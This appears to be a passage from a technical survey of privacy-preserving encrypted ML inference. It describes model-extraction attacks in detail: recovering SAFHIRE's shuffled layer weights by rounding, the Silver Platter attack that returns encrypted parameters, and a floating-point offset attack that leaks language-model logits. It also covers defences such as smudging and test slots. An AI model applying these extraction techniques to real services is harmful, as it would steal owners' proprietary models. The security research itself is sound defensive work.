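A client with its own key has no reason to attack that key, but it may learn something about the model from the noise. Suppose it encrypts a number with noise 4 and the server multiplies the ciphertext by a secret weight of 3, which raises the noise to 12. The client knows the original noise because it made the ciphertext, and it can find the new noise by decrypting, so it can work out the weight. Preventing this leak requires circuit privacy. *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) defines this as the requirement that a ciphertext leak nothing about the computation that produced it.

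After an encrypted argmax, the link between the noise and any single weight is much less direct, because every multiplication and bootstrap adds more noise. Kanpak and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone could exploit the noise left by their circuit. The server can guard against this by adding smudging noise before it returns the label, which takes a single addition.

Proving that this is enough is harder. *Provably Secure Approximate Computation Protocols from CKKS* (2025) finds that smudging gives the standard guarantee when only one party has a private input. In private classification, the client's data and the server's model are both private. If each party simply adds independent noise, the protocol meets only a weaker definition of security.

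### Shuffled layers in SAFHIRE

Hybrid services avoid bootstrapping by letting the client decrypt between layers. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFHIRE, in which the server computes each linear layer on encrypted values. The client decrypts the result, applies ReLU and encrypts it again for the next layer. This makes SAFHIRE 1.5 to 10.5 times faster than Orion, a leading system that keeps everything encrypted. With a GPU, it classifies a CIFAR-10 image using ResNet-20 in as little as 13.65 seconds.

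The client sees the output of every linear layer, which is a drawback because it could copy each one with d + 1 queries. SAFHIRE's server therefore shuffles each layer's outputs into a secret order. ReLU acts on each number separately, so the client can apply it without knowing the order, and the server restores the order before the next layer. Biswas and colleagues argue that the shuffling and the encryption noise together give a differential-privacy guarantee that protects the model.

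In July 2026, Kim and Lee showed in *Shuffling is Not Enough* that this argument fails. SAFHIRE's results lie on a grid of evenly spaced values, and decryption is correct only if the noise is smaller than half a step, so the client can remove all the noise by rounding. They also point out that the guarantee concerns how well two inputs to one model can be told apart, whereas an attacker who wants the model needs to tell two models apart.

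Suppose a layer has no biases and three output neurons with weights (2, −1), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The query (1, 0) returns 2, 0 and 1 in some order, and (0, 1) returns −1, 3 and 1 in some order. The client then knows every weight attached to each input, but not which neuron each weight belongs to.

Kim and Lee recovered these sorted lists without error for all 21 linear layers of a ResNet-20, working on encrypted data with the Concrete library. The attack took d + 1 queries for each layer and 5,712 in total. The client can attack hidden layers directly because SAFHIRE lets it send any values it likes in each round. Drawing a new order for every query doesn't prevent the attack. In hidden layers, the client then probes a random column each time and has to continue until every column has turned up, which takes about 5,400 queries for the widest layer instead of 577.

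The sorted lists don't contain a full set of weights, but an attacker could probably recover more. Kim and Lee assume that the order stays fixed during the d + 1 queries. If it does, the client doesn't need to sort, because each neuron's value always arrives in the same position. The positions also match from one layer to the next, so the client would get a working copy of the network if it is a plain stack of layers. Even if the order changes, the client can link columns by combining them in one query. In the small example, the query (1, 10) returns −8, 30 and 11. Given the values already known, these results can only come from the weight pairs (2, −1), (0, 3) and (1, 1). This works as long as the results fit in the layer's number range.

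Kim and Lee used the lists to tell apart all 20 ResNet-20 networks they had trained separately and to trace all 15 fine-tuned networks to the right parent. Their evidence that the lists help with distillation is weaker. With 5,000 queries, adding the recovered column sizes raised a copy's accuracy from 71.6% to 74.7%, but column sizes from an unrelated model raised it to 74.0%, so most of the gain didn't come from stolen information.

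Adding more noise isn't a practical defence. With noise at 100 times the normal limit, Kim and Lee still identified all 20 models, and the service's accuracy stayed at 82.2%. At 1,000 times the limit, identification failed, but accuracy fell to 59.0%. Repeating queries would also reduce the noise.

SAFHIRE leaves the last layer unshuffled so that the client can read the label, but this also gives the client all the scores. An encrypted argmax at the end would hide those scores but not the earlier layers. Kim and Lee's theorem doesn't cover PermLLM, the language-model protocol that lets the client see shuffled scores, because they treat its shuffling as a different kind.

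Intermediate values can also leak by accident. Fang and colleagues found that SIMC may expose the inputs and outputs of its non-linear layers if an implementer combines it with reusable garbled circuits. Ordinary linear regression can then recover the weights. In their test on a fully connected layer, the mean squared error of the recovered weights and biases stayed below 0.0001.

### A server that returns the model

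Label-only output also depends on the server computing the label. An owner who runs the server has no reason to reveal the model's parameters, but *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) considers an owner who rents computing power from a third party. The owner encrypts the model, the client encrypts its input, and decrypting a result requires both of their keys. A dishonest server that colludes with the client can return the encrypted parameters instead of the label. The owner sees only a ciphertext, so it helps decrypt the parameters without noticing. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack.

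HE-OFT has the same weakness if its server is dishonest. Kanpak and colleagues prove that no client can protect itself by examining the ciphertext, because a client that could tell an encrypted label from an encrypted row of the model would have broken the encryption. With four classes, the whole shared head fits in one ciphertext, so a single dishonest request could reveal it.

In SONNI, the owner hides test values among the client's data. The server has to compute a second function, known only to the owner, on these values, and it can't tell which slots contain them. The client and owner then compare hashes of the test results, and the owner helps to decrypt the answer only if they match. If m of the d + m slots contain tests, a server that steals k parameters escapes detection with probability at most

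(d / (d + m))ᵏ, apart from the negligible chance of breaking the encryption or the hash.

Using two of 1,024 slots (0.2%) for tests reduces the chance of stealing all 32,768 parameters of a small model, one per answer, to 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸. But two test slots are too few if the server fills half the slots of a single answer with parameters, because it then avoids both tests about a quarter of the time. With 32 test slots, that chance falls below one in a billion, although a server that steals only ten parameters still succeeds 72% of the time.

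SONNI's shuffling doesn't work with computations that rotate a ciphertext's slots. Phoenix's argmax and the tournament both rely on rotations, so they would need another kind of check. Kanpak and colleagues suggest having a second party repeat the server's computation and compare the two ciphertexts bit by bit. This is possible in HE-OFT because its server restores levels by deterministic bootstrapping instead of asking the clients for fresh randomness. Repeating every query in full doubles the computation. A cryptographic proof of correct evaluation would avoid the repetition, but HE-OFT doesn't include one.

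### Offsets before the argmax

A service can also reveal scores by letting the client add offsets to them before the argmax, as some language-model interfaces do. In exact arithmetic, the earlier attacks on such interfaces recover only the differences between tokens' scores, because adding the same amount to every score never changes which token scores highest.

Chen and Gong showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (October 2026) that rounding reveals the scores themselves. The spacing between 32-bit floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two. For example, neighbouring values are 2⁻¹⁹ apart just below 32 and 2⁻¹⁸ apart just above it.

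Their example compares two tokens with scores of 30 and 28 to two with scores of 29.875 and 27.875. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the probabilities are identical. The client adds 2 to the first token's score and 4 + 3 × 2⁻²¹ to the second's. In exact arithmetic, the second token would win by 3 × 2⁻²¹ in both cases. With the higher scores, both sums round to 32, because the spacing between representable numbers there is too coarse to keep that lead. The first token then wins if the system's tie-breaking rule favours it. With the lower scores, the sums are near 31.875, where the spacing is finer, and the second token wins. The client can therefore tell from the returned token which pair of scores the model had.

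A client can recover both scores exactly by choosing such offsets adaptively, using at most 52 returned tokens, including two to select the pair. For negative scores, the maximum is 49. These limits assume that the scores stay the same between queries, that the system always picks the highest-scoring token, and that the client knows roughly where the scores lie. Chen and Gong also tested a version that searches two ranges and checks its own results. On Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, it succeeded in all 384 runs across three widely used serving systems, with an average of 118.5 calls.

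The result concerns language-model interfaces, and none of the encrypted classifiers discussed here accepts offsets. If one did, the older attack on score gaps would already undo much of the benefit of encrypted argmax. With ten classes, a client could measure each of the nine gaps for any input to 16 bits, using at most 144 labels in total, and then run any attack that needs only the differences between scores. The rounding attack probably wouldn't carry over to CKKS, which stores numbers at a fixed scale, so their spacing doesn't change with their size. For ordinary language-model services, Chen and Gong suggest subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding the client's offsets. In their controlled tests, this removed every difference the attack relied on.
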